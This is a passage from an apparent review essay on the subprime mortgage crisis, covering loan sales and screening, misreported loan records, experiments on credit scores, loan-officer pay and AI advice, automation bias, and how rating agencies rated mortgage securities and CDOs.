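The bank kept the better loans only among fully documented loans where it dealt with the borrower directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the bank was most likely to have useful soft information of its own about these borrowers. Brokers supplied about 90 percent of the bank's loans.

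Jiang and colleagues also found signs of weaker screening where loans were easier to sell. But this finding relies on credit score cutoffs, including 620, so Bubb and Kaufman's objection applies to it.

The loans a bank sells can do better than the ones it keeps, even if the bank has screened borrowers less carefully. Suppose that 10 of every 100 loans go bad when a bank screens carefully, and 30 go bad when it doesn't. Of those 30 bad loans, 5 fail before the bank can sell them. The bank sells 90 of the other 95 loans, chosen at random, and keeps 10, including the 5 that have already failed. About 26 percent of the sold loans then go bad, compared with about 63 percent of the ones it keeps. The sold loans are still more than twice as likely to go bad as carefully screened ones.

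To find out who had the advantage, Jiang and colleagues used each loan's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely it was to be sold and to become delinquent. They measured the correlation, ρ, between the parts of the two outcomes that these characteristics could not explain. A positive ρ would mean that the bank was using private knowledge to get rid of bad loans, while a negative one would mean that buyers were avoiding them. The estimates were negative for every group, at about −0.04 for loans the bank made directly and −0.11 for brokered loans.

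Buyers had this advantage because they decided later than the bank did. A sale to a private investor took about 60 days on average and sometimes 120, and many contracts let the buyer return a loan that went bad soon after the sale. Only about 3 percent of the bank's direct loans and 5 to 6 percent of its brokered loans became delinquent within six months, but these loans accounted for all of the buyers' advantage on direct loans and more than half of it on brokered ones. Buyers also avoided places where house prices had fallen since the bank made the loan, and this accounted for the rest of their advantage on brokered loans.

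Jiang and colleagues found that the gap for brokered loans remained among loans made before June 2007. The market freeze that year could have left the bank stuck with bad loans, but it can't fully explain the gap.

These results suggest that investors did check some loans. Private buyers typically asked for the records of a random 5 to 10 percent of the loans, and some also asked for the worst ones. But their checks mostly caught problems that had already appeared in payment records or local house prices, and could not replace a call to the borrower's employer before the bank approved the loan.

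The study has no data on what buyers paid, although bank staff said they rarely cut prices to make a sale. The bank was also unusual. It grew by more than 50 percent a year from 2004 to 2006, and 71 percent of its loans had low documentation. The federal government took it over in mid-2008 (Elul 2015, *Securitization and Mortgage Default*).

### Sold and kept loans across the market

Elul compared loans that went into private securities with similar loans that did not, using records covering about 70 percent of the mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. Among prime loans, which went to borrowers with good credit, the securitized ones became delinquent more often. The difference was largest for adjustable-rate loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. On average, 2.2 percent of these loans became delinquent each quarter, and private securitization added about 0.66 percentage points,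 an increase of 30 percent.

Securitized subprime loans at first seemed to perform better than those lenders kept, as they had at the single bank. Elul traced this to borrowers who stopped paying almost at once. Among the smaller adjustable-rate subprime loans, nearly 34 percent of those lenders kept became delinquent within six months, compared with 20 percent of those they securitized. When Elul dropped every loan with a missed payment in the first six months, the apparent advantage disappeared. Securitized loans in this adjustable-rate group then did significantly worse than kept ones, and the difference came from loans with low documentation.

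The results for prime loans deserve more attention than they usually get, because about 80 percent of mortgages in those years were prime. Securitized prime loans did worse than other prime loans even when Elul compared loans from the same lender, except among large fixed-rate loans. But the difference emerged mostly after 2006. Until then, securitized prime loans with fixed rates had done no worse than the others, and those with adjustable rates only slightly worse, so investors who judged the loans by their early performance would have had little warning.

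Elul interprets the difference as adverse selection. If so, it is poor evidence that lenders had stopped screening, because a lender has to learn something about its borrowers before it can pick out the bad loans to sell. Lenders might instead have decided early on which loans to sell and then checked those less carefully. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the remedies differ. Making lenders sell a random selection of loans would stop them from picking out the bad ones, but would do little to make them investigate borrowers.

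### False records

Many of the loan records, which the comparisons so far have taken at face value, were wrong. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, checked what sellers told investors about mortgages against independent records. In 7 to 14 percent of loans, they found false information about the borrower's equity, the part of the house's value that the borrower owned free of debt. The problem affected securities from all the reputable firms in the study.

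Loan records can mislead investors by leaving out a second mortgage. Suppose someone buys a $200,000 house with a first mortgage of $160,000 and a second of $40,000. If the records show only the first, an investor will think the borrower put in 20 percent, when the borrower put in nothing and will owe more than the house is worth if its price falls at all.

Loans with false information defaulted at a 70 percent higher rate than similar loans, but these loans can explain only a small part of the crisis. If 7 to 14 percent of loans had false information and defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of the others, the extra defaults would make up about 5 to 9 percent of all defaults.

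In a 2016 study, finance researchers John Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana looked for a wider range of problems. They compared loan records with other data to find unreported second mortgages, investors who claimed they would live in the house, and inflated appraisals. They found at least one of these in 48.8 percent of the loans in private mortgage securities. This figure is a less clear measure of dishonesty, because an appraiser can overestimate a house's value by mistake, especially when prices are rising quickly.

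Real Estate Research's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a response from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta to a draft by Piskorski and colleagues, argues that deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. Some evidence supports this, since even the reported loan-to-value ratios of subprime loans rose over the years that Rajan and colleagues studied, and investors kept buying. But investors who accepted the reported risk might have demanded a lower price had they known it was greater. Piskorski and colleagues found that investors who held the misreported loans suffered severe losses.

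### Careless screening and fraud

A lender screens carelessly if it doesn't try to find out whether a borrower can repay. Fraud requires someone to give false information on purpose. The two often occur together, for example when an applicant invents an income and the lender doesn't ask for a pay slip. But a lender can screen carelessly and still pass on accurate records of a risky loan, and someone can falsify a careful lender's accurate records after the loan is made.

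Piskorski and colleagues concluded that the false information probably entered the records on their way from the lender to the investor. Better screening of borrowers would not have prevented this. To detect it, an investor would have needed to compare the seller's figures with an outside source, as the researchers later did.

In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil compared low- and full-documentation loans at a large national bank. Recorded characteristics of the loans and borrowers did not explain why low-documentation loans became delinquent more often. They estimated that false incomes could account for about half of the difference. Brokered loans also became delinquent more often than loans the bank made directly, but recorded characteristics explained more than three-quarters of that difference. The bank could see most of what made brokered loans riskier and made them anyway,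 which looks more like a lax standard than a failure to investigate.

False records also make the evidence from default models harder to interpret. If more applicants invent their incomes, or more appraisers inflate house values, a model fitted to honest records will predict too few defaults, even if lenders screen as carefully as before. The error will probably be largest for low-documentation loans, which is where Rajan and colleagues found the largest errors. They reply that a careful lender could have caught much of the manipulation, so missing it is itself a loss of soft information. That is fair for a false income that a phone call would expose, but not for a second mortgage that the lender recorded correctly and someone else later left out.

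### Who borrowed

Economists also disagree about which borrowers drove the boom. If the growth in borrowing came mainly from people with low incomes or poor credit, weaker screening is a natural explanation for the crisis. If borrowing grew about equally across income and credit groups, optimism about house prices seems more important.

In a 2009 study, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi compared ZIP codes and argued that lenders had expanded credit to weak borrowers. According to Elul's summary, defaults later rose most where subprime securitization had grown fastest. But ZIP code averages can't show which residents took out the loans or defaulted, whether lenders deliberately sold the worst loans, or whether investors knowingly took on more risk.

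Manuel Adelino, Antoinette Schoar and Felipe Severino challenged this account in a 2016 study. They found that mortgage lending had grown across the income distribution, and that middle-income borrowers and people with good credit scores made up a larger share of defaults in the crisis than before it. Foote and colleagues similarly found that loans grew by about the same proportion at every income level.

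Much of the dispute is about false records. Mian and Sufi replied that many applicants had overstated their incomes, so some borrowers who looked middle-class on paper were actually poorer. This objection is strong against evidence that uses the incomes on loan applications, but weaker against comparisons of ZIP codes ranked by income from tax records, which false mortgage applications don't affect. Adelino and colleagues found that the shares of lending going to richer and poorer ZIP codes had changed little during the boom.

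Each side is partly right, because they emphasize different quantities. Suppose 20 of every 100 loans go to weak borrowers, whose default rate rises from 10 to 30 percent, and 80 go to stronger borrowers, whose default rate rises from 1 to 6 percent. Each group then accounts for 4 extra defaults. Weak borrowers are still five times as likely to default as stronger ones, but preventing all of their extra defaults would remove only half of the increase.

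Broad growth in borrowing explains the boom's size more convincingly than weak screening of subprime borrowers does. Weak screening can still explain why losses began in the subprime market and were so concentrated there. But a lender that verified every subprime applicant's employment could still have lost money on prime borrowers who, like the lender, expected house prices to keep rising.

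## Experiments on how scores, pay and AI advice affect checking

Loan records show which loans went bad, but rarely how carefully anyone checked the borrower first. In an experiment, researchers can give some people a credit score, a bonus or a machine's advice, and compare their work with that of people doing the same task without it. None of the experiments in this section involved subprime mortgages, but they are a more direct test than loan records of whether a tool or a pay scheme makes people check less.

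### A credit score for loan committees in Colombia

BancaMia, a Colombian bank, makes small unsecured loans to businesses that have no audited accounts. A loan officer visits each business and might, for example, estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. The officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then meet as a committee to decide on the loan. If they can't decide, they refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information, and both are expensive.

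In 2010, the bank had a consulting firm build a model that estimated the probability of default from the information in each application. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested the model's score on 1,421 applications in eight branches over four months. They randomly assigned each application to one of three groups when the committee began to discuss it, so the assignment could not affect how the officer had prepared it. The committee never saw the score for 335 applications and saw it from the start for 563. For the other 523, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and made a final one.

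Without a score, committees failed to decide on 11 percent of applications. Scores cut this by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42 percent. Committees with scores also spent 0.76 minutes longer on each application, a 16 percent increase over the average of 4.7 minutes. The extra time went mostly to hard cases. Scores did not significantly change the length of the quickest quarter of discussions, but they raised the 75th percentile of discussion time by about 0.7 minutes.

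So committees still put in their own effort when they had the score, and they seem to have spent more of it on difficult applications. But they sent officers back for more information less often, which is one kind of checking. For every 100 applications, they spent about 76 more minutes in discussion and made two fewer referrals to regional managers and two fewer requests for more information. The evidence for longer discussions is weaker for applications where the committee saw the score from the start, which is how a bank would normally use it. Those discussions were on average only 0.45 minutes longer, which could be chance, although the difference is larger and statistically significant after adjusting for loan size and other features.

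The provisional decisions help explain why committees worked harder. Committees that knew a score was coming were 3.9 percentage points more likely to reach a decision before they saw it, which is three-quarters of the eventual increase in that group. They could not yet have learned anything from the score, and it was based only on information already in the file. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score mainly gave committee members a stronger incentive to use what they knew. Members may have wanted to look like good judges, or felt safer making a decision they could later justify with a number. A provisional decision is also easier to make than a binding one, which could explain some of the effect, but the committees almost never changed their decisions afterward.

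It is less clear whether the decisions got better. The randomized comparison found no significant change in defaults, but it was too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement. Committees also seem to have learned to guess the scores within about two months, which would have improved their decisions on applications without scores. Paravisini and Schoar therefore compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores. Defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the branches with scores, against a base rate of 9.5 percent. This comparison was not randomized, and the result is only marginally significant. Still, defaults should have gone up if committees had started ignoring soft information.

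### Paying for approvals in a laboratory

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper had 206 loan officers from Indian banks assess real applications for small business loans. The researchers already knew how each loan had turned out. Each session had six files: four loans that the borrower had repaid on time, one that had gone bad, and one application that the original lender had refused.

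The researchers varied the officers' pay at random. The basic scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for declining. A volume scheme paid 20 rupees for every approval, and a strict scheme rewarded good loans but deducted 100 rupees for each bad one. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees to open each additional section of a file.

Officers approved 71 percent of loans under the basic scheme and about 8 percentage points more under volume pay, including more of the bad loans. Profit per loan fell by up to 5 percent of the median loan size. Officers on volume pay also rated the same borrowers as safer, although nobody paid them for their ratings. The difference was up to 0.16 standard deviations in the paper's main results and up to 0.3 in its introduction. A manager who looked only at the ratings could have thought the bank was making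 safer loans.

But officers on volume pay did not read significantly less of each file. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop, but it suggests that much of the harm came from officers applying a looser standard to what they read, rather than from reading less.

The strict scheme made officers read more. When reading was free, they opened about 0.4 more sections than the average of 5.1. When they had to pay to read, they opened 0.8 to 1.2 more than the average of 4.0. They were also 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan. The extra reading disappeared when the researchers delayed the bonus by 90 days. This is a problem for tying mortgage staff's pay to repayment, because a default can take years to appear.

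The officers never met the borrowers, so the experiment shows how they used hard information but not whether they would have collected soft information. The officers also had less to lose than at work, where bad decisions could hurt their careers.

### Paying for approvals at a US bank

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a similar change at a large US bank. In 2005, the bank cut salaries by 20 percent for about half of its small business loan officers in New England and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly the officer decided. The other officers stayed on fixed salaries. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers in 2004 and 2005.

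The bank wanted officers to find new customers, but applications did not increase. Officers on bonuses made about 31 percent more loans from the same kind of applications, and their loans were about 15 percent larger. Among their borrowers, 17.4 percent received more than they had asked for, compared with about 3.5 percent of those served by officers on fixed salaries.

The new loans looked no riskier on paper and carried similar interest rates, but their default rate was about 1.2 percentage points higher than the 4.3 percent among other officers' loans, an increase of 28 percent (24 percent by the simpler comparison in the paper's abstract). The influence of outside credit scores on approvals nearly doubled, while the influence of the officers' own risk ratings fell by about two-thirds. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers were ignoring bad news that did not show up in the hard information.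 This is plausible, but it can't explain all the extra defaults, because some came from lending people more than they had asked for.

The bonus also made a model fail to predict defaults. The model, fitted to the bank's 2004 loans, still worked on 2005 loans made by officers on fixed salaries, but not on those made by officers on bonuses. It failed mainly on loans that were larger than the borrower had requested. Rajan and colleagues blamed loan sales for a similar failure in subprime mortgages, but this bank kept every loan it made, so loan sales can't explain the failure here. Pay based on loan volume was common in US lending at the time, so it could have caused some of the subprime errors too.

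The bank gave the bonus to officers whose records were on one of two computer systems left over from earlier mergers, rather than choosing officers at random. The two groups had similar applications and loans in 2004, but each system came from a different bank, so a problem that affected only one bank's old branches in 2005 could look like an effect of the bonus. Such a problem is unlikely to explain the extra lending, because lending jumped as soon as the bonus began and stayed high all year.

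The bank dropped the scheme in early 2006 because defaults were higher than expected. It still owned the loans, so it had good reason to check how they were performing.

### Re-entering data until the program approved

A bank could try to solve this problem by letting a program make the decision. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that did so. The study is observational and uses the bank's records of 242,011 consumer loan applications between May 2008 and June 2010.

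Loan officers typed in each applicant's details, and the program gave a rating from 1 (best) to 24. It rejected anyone rated worse than a cutoff. Officers could not overrule it, but they could change the details and try again. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether borrowers repaid.

In one case from May 2009, a customer applied for a €4,000 loan. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the program returned a rating of 12, one worse than the cutoff of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which was enough to pass. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again, after which the officer put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

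Officers re-entered data most often for applications that had just failed, and when the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the extra attempts moved to the new cutoff. Some re-entries may have corrected honest mistakes, but such corrections shouldn't make a loan more likely to default. The table compares loans that had the same final rating but took different numbers of attempts.

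| Period | Final rating | Extra defaults on loans with more than two attempts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| May–December 2008 | 14 (at the cutoff) | 5.1 |
| May–December 2008 | 12 | 0.5 |
| January 2009–June 2010 | 11 (at the cutoff) | 2.3 |
| January 2009–June 2010 | 9 | −0.2 |

Repeated attempts were associated with more defaults only at the cutoff, where changing the data could turn a rejection into a loan. Defaults were also higher when the officer had made the attempts quickly or had lowered the customer's recorded debts and expenses, which are easier to leave out than income is to invent. These patterns are strong evidence of manipulation, but weaker evidence that the bonus caused it, because there was no comparison group without a bonus.

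*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version, estimates that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The bank's main systems kept only the final attempt. One risk management system stored every attempt, but the bank rarely used it and most officers didn't know about it. Managers could have used a simple count of attempts to decide which loans to look at.

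### Machines against people, and people with machines

Removing human judgment can still improve lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares an algorithm with human underwriters in a randomized experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complex ones.

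This is evidence against some subprime lenders' claim that unusual borrowers need a human underwriter. The algorithm's advantage was also larger near approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Some of the advantage may therefore come from underwriters' incentive to bend the rules, as well as from the algorithm's better predictions. These results fit the 1990s test in which Freddie Mac's software outperformed human reviewers.

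People can improve a machine's decisions even when the machine is more accurate than they are overall. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores to a large group of lenders. They gave a random half of the lenders a slider for adjusting the score. According to *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), after lenders departed from the credit limit that the model recommended, late payments fell by more and customers placed larger orders. The lenders may have had information about these customers that the model lacked. But they chose which scores to adjust, so the adjusted cases are not a random sample.

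*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), another observational study, finds a similar pattern in records from a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers there make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. They added more to profits when decisions used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

### Automation bias

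Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. In a 2022 paper, the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested it on 181 professional recruiters who were assessing job applications. Dell'Acqua randomly gave some of them a more accurate AI and others a less accurate one. The recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, followed its recommendations more often and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI.

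A better tool can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a machine's mistakes cost 40 each, and a person can catch half of them by checking every case at a cost of 1 per case. If the machine is wrong in 6 percent of cases, checking saves 0.5 × 0.06 × 40 = 1.2 per case, so the person checks, and 3 percent of cases still go wrong. If a better machine is wrong in only 4.5 percent of cases, checking saves 0.9 per case, which is less than it costs. The person stops checking, and the share of cases that go wrong rises to 4.5 percent.

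In this example, it makes sense to stop checking because the total cost per case, including checking, falls from 2.2 to 1.8 despite more mistakes. But a checker who doesn't bear the full cost of a mistake may stop too early. If they bear only half of it, checking the less accurate machine saves them 0.6, which is less than checking costs them, so they stop even though checking would save 1.2 overall. A lender that sells its loans has the same problem, which would exist even if the checker judged the machine's accuracy perfectly. Someone who overestimates the machine would stop even sooner.

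Experts can show automation bias too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 randomized study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI help. This figure alone doesn't show that the AI did harm. If clinicians made 20 errors without AI and 11 with it, including 5 from automation bias, they would still make fewer errors with the AI.

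Asking people to question AI advice may improve their decisions. The most relevant recent test is *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, discusses the experiment in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The result is encouraging because such an instruction is easy to give, but on its own it may do less for officers whose bonus depends on approving the loan.

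### When tools replace checking

A tool's effect seems to depend partly on what it leaves people to decide. The Colombian committees rejected almost none of the applications they decided on. They mainly chose how much to lend, which a default score doesn't specify. Dell'Acqua's recruiters got a recommendation that they could simply accept. The mortgage programs of the 1990s went further, because an "accept" let a loan skip human review.

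Checking also depends on whether the person has a reason to get the decision right. The Colombian committees' bonuses depended partly on repayment, and everyone in the room could compare their judgment with the score. The European officers earned more by lending more, and they treated the program as an obstacle. A tool is therefore most likely to reduce checking when it gives a complete answer that is usually right to someone who gains from a quick approval. It is more likely to improve checking when people still have to decide, have information that the model lacks, and expect someone to notice if they choose badly.

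No single experiment varied all of these conditions, so this conclusion rests on comparing banks, countries and tasks that differ in many other ways. It would be better supported if researchers gave similar loan officers the same score and varied only whether it came with a recommendation, or only how the officers were paid.

### How close these settings are to subprime lending

The evidence on pay applies most directly to US subprime lending. Mortgage brokers earned fees when loans closed, so they had at least as little reason to be careful as the officers paid by volume. The manipulation at the European bank is also relevant to subprime lenders that used software. The bank's officers had to keep documents such as salary certificates, and the bank checked a random sample. A low-documentation loan might have left nothing to check, so false figures would have been even easier to enter.

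The Colombian experiment is less similar to subprime mortgage lending. The average applicant asked for about $1,550, and about 85 percent had borrowed from the bank before. The committee also included the person who had visited the business, while a subprime lender often dealt with the borrower through a broker. The car loans in *Rise of the Machines* came from one of the ten largest auto lenders, so they are closer to mass-market consumer lending, but cars usually lose value, whereas house prices rose for most of the boom.

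None of these studies varied whether the lender could sell its loans, so they can't show how loan sales and software worked together. They also took place where bad decisions showed up fairly quickly. The New England bank saw the extra defaults within about a year and ended its bonus scheme. A subprime lender that made the same mistake in 2004 might have seen few early defaults, because borrowers in trouble could still refinance or sell their homes.

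## Credit ratings compared with later losses

Rating agencies also had to judge loans whose defaults might not appear for years, and their mistakes could affect large sums of money. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007 and gave its top rating to 90 percent of them by value.

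### How agencies rated a mortgage security

The top rating is AAA, which Moody's writes as Aaa. Below it come AA, A and BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating, and then BB, B and the various grades of C. Standard & Poor's and Fitch, the third large agency, based their ratings on the probability of default. Moody's used the expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the investment that a default would cost. From about 1996 to 2006, it rated subprime deals roughly as follows:

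1. It estimated the average loss on the pool from the credit scores, down payments, debts and other recorded facts, then raised or lowered the estimate according to the quality of the originator.
2. It estimated how far losses might stray from that average. It assumed less variation for pools with many loans from many places, where defaults are less likely to happen together.
3. From these two numbers, it drew a curve that gave a probability to every possible level of loss.
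4. For each tranche, it calculated the expected loss after the tranches below had absorbed their share.
5. It compared the result with a fixed limit for each rating. A committee could then make adjustments before voting on the final rating.

The limit for Aaa was an expected loss of 0.0016 percent over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. In the earlier pool of 100, the junior tranches bear the first 20 of losses, so the senior tranche would lose 10 of its 80 if the pool lost 30. Assuming that is the only possible loss above 20, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it gives the senior tranche an expected loss of 0.00125 percent, which qualifies for Aaa. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is almost eight times the limit. A few years of subprime data aren't enough to distinguish between these two probabilities, so the rating depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

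The most important assumption was about house prices. In 2003, Moody's introduced a model for prime and Alt-A loans that simulated each loan under 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average. Moody's began using a similar model for subprime loans only in late 2006. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces an investor's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff reportedly said that their model assumed steadily rising prices and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period.

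Moody's rated a CDO by estimating default rates from the ratings of the securities inside it, not from the mortgages behind them. It then added an assumption about how likely those securities were to default together. The agency was therefore relying on ratings itself, and any error in the securities' ratings carried over into the CDO's rating.

### How a small error in correlation changes the risk

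Coval and colleagues begin with two bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of defaulting. A junior tranche takes a loss if either bond defaults, and a senior tranche takes one only if both do. The chance that both default is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the chance that one bond defaults. ρ is the default correlation, which is 0 if the defaults are unrelated and 1 if the bonds always default together. The senior tranche has a 1 percent chance of a loss when ρ is 0 and a 10 percent chance when ρ is 1. When ρ is only 0.1, the chance is already 1.9 percent.

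The same thing happens in a CDO that holds ten mezzanine tranches, each from a different mortgage pool. Suppose each mezzanine tranche either pays in full or fails completely, with a 5 percent chance of failing. The CDO's junior tranches absorb the first two failures, so its senior tranche loses money if three or more fail. Suppose too that there is a 5 percent chance of a national fall in house prices, which would make every mezzanine tranche more likely to fail. In the table, each mezzanine tranche's overall chance of failure stays at 5 percent, and only the part of it that comes from the fall in prices changes.

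| Chance that each tranche fails if house prices fall | Chance if they don't | Default correlation | Chance that the CDO's senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.2% |
| 24% | 4% | 0.04 | 2.8% |
| 43% | 3% | 0.16 | 4.6% |

An analyst who assumes no correlation when the true correlation is 0.04 underestimates the senior tranche's risk by more than half. The mistake is easy to make because the tranches do fail independently as long as house prices keep rising, so more data from those years would not reveal it.

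Coval and colleagues ran a larger simulation with 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and the default correlation within each CDO was 0.2. The middle tranche of each CDO absorbed losses between 6 and 12 percent, and the senior tranche absorbed losses above 12 percent. They then put the 40 middle tranches into a second CDO and divided it the same way. The table shows how the ratings change if the bonds are riskier or more correlated than the agency assumed. It leaves out plus and minus signs.

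| What the bonds turn out to be like | Senior tranche of an original CDO | Middle tranche of the second CDO |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation of 0.4 | A | B |
| Correlation of 0.6 | BBB | C |
| 7.5% chance of default | AAA | BBB |
| 10% chance of default | A | Below the rating scale |

If the chance of default doubles, the original senior tranches may lose their rating, but their expected payoff falls by only 0.01 percent. The middle tranche of the second CDO loses half of its expected payoff. CDOs made from mezzanine mortgage tranches resemble the second CDO. In the simulation, defaults in different pools are unrelated, but mortgage pools were all exposed to national house prices, so the simulation probably understates the danger for those CDOs.

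### What the ratings got right and wrong

Ratings on mortgage securities contained useful information. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90 percent of those issued. They measured how strict a rating was by the share of the deal that ranked below AAA and so protected the AAA securities. This share averaged 17.6 percent for subprime deals and 6.9 percent for Alt-A deals. Agencies generally required more protection when the loans were riskier, and deals with more protection later had more early defaults.

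To test whether rating standards changed, Ashcraft and colleagues built a simple default model and refitted it for every six months of deals. They avoided hindsight by using only data available before those deals were issued. After adjusting for the risk this model predicted, they found that the agencies became stricter between 2001 and 2004. Then, between early 2005 and mid-2007, risk-adjusted protection fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. Actual protection hardly changed in those years, because the agencies did not ask for more as loans got worse and house price growth slowed.

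The agencies also missed differences between deals issued at the same time. Among deals from the same quarter with the same protection, those for which a simple model predicted a 10 percent higher default rate had 8 to 15 percent more early defaults. If the ratings had fully used the available information, the model should not have been able to improve on them.

Deals with many low-documentation loans did worse still, even compared with other deals that were risky according to the model. This was true in every year from 2001 to 2007, so the housing crash can't be the whole explanation. An agency could see that a loan had low documentation and ask for more protection, but it couldn't learn what the lender had never found out about the borrower. Rajan and colleagues found that default models also made their largest errors on low-documentation loans.

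Standards may have declined partly because the agencies were slow to react, rather than because they chose to lower them. Loans made between 2003 and 2005 had few early defaults, which could have reassured the agencies for too long. But Frank Raiter, who had run Standard & Poor's mortgage ratings group, told the Senate that the agency had a better model and didn't fully adopt it. Ashcraft and colleagues cite his testimony that the new model used more loans and more recent defaults, and that the agency repeatedly delayed it in 2004 and 2005. Raiter thought it would have required much more protection for the riskiest deals.

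### CDOs with nearly the same share of AAA

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) point out in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that 70 to 85 percent of a securitization typically received a AAA rating, whatever the collateral. This uniformity is odd if ratings measure risk, because riskier collateral should support a smaller AAA tranche. It also meant that any mistake in a rating model was repeated in many CDOs, which made them more likely to fail together.

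They also examined CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. On average, about 70 percent of the securities in these CDOs were backed by home loans, and another 19 percent were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. Most of the borrowers had therefore bought or refinanced near the peak in house prices, even if the loans came from many states.

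Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a top rating agency frequently made the AAA tranche larger than its main model implied. The increases tended to be largest for CDOs whose AAA tranche was smallest according to the model. This helps explain why CDOs with different collateral ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

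Griffin and Tang found that CDOs with large adjustments to the model's result later suffered more severe downgrades than the rest. If the committees had departed from the model for good reasons, such as a strong manager or a legal protection that the model leaves out, these CDOs should have done about as well as the others. In Costello, Down and Mehta's experiment, lenders who adjusted machine-generated credit scores seem to have improved on the machine, but they had their own money at risk. Rating agencies had none at risk, and their fees came from the firms that wanted larger AAA tranches.

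### Paying for one's own rating

Until the 1970s, investors paid the agencies for ratings. The agencies then switched to charging the bond's issuer, an arrangement called issuer-pays. It resembles AI developers paying their own evaluators. For a mortgage deal, the arranger chose which agencies to hire. By 2006, ratings of structured securities brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue, compared with 32 percent from corporate bonds.

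When issuers pay for ratings, the ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest. Suppose 78 percent of a deal should be rated AAA, and two agencies independently estimate that share at 74, 78 or 82 percent with equal probability. Each agency is right on average. But if the arranger sees both estimates and pays only for the more generous one, a practice called rating shopping, the published share averages about 79.8 percent. If the security is harder to assess and the estimates are 70, 78 or 86 percent, the average rises to about 81.6 percent.

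The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp found in a 2009 model that ratings inflation generally grows as a security becomes more complex, because agencies disagree more and the arranger has more to gain from choosing between them. The poor performance of low-documentation deals fits this prediction, but it could also mean that every agency underestimated the risk of the same loans.

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modeled agencies that may knowingly give a rating they don't believe. In their model, inflating a rating earns an agency a larger fee now but damages its reputation if investors find out. If an inflated rating earns an extra $1 million and being caught would cost $20 million, inflating it pays as long as the chance of being caught is below 5 percent. The temptation to inflate is greatest in a boom, when fees are high and few securities default. This fits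 the fall in standards from 2005 to mid-2007, when the most deals came to market. It doesn't explain as easily why agencies became stricter from 2001 to 2004, when the market was also growing.

The evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if arrangers dropped the stricter agencies. But more than 80 percent of tranches had two or three ratings. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* reports that at least two agencies rated the senior tranches of over 99 percent of the deals in its sample. Choosing a single lenient agency therefore can't explain most of the bad ratings.

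For CDOs, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found the opposite pattern, with AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulting more often than those rated by only one. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Benmelech and Dlugosz counted downgrades across many kinds of securities. The CDO study suggests that agencies catered to arrangers by loosening their own ratings to keep up with a competitor. They adjusted their model's results upward when the other agency's assumptions were more lenient. When agencies cater, a second rating gives investors little protection because it is partly a response to the first.

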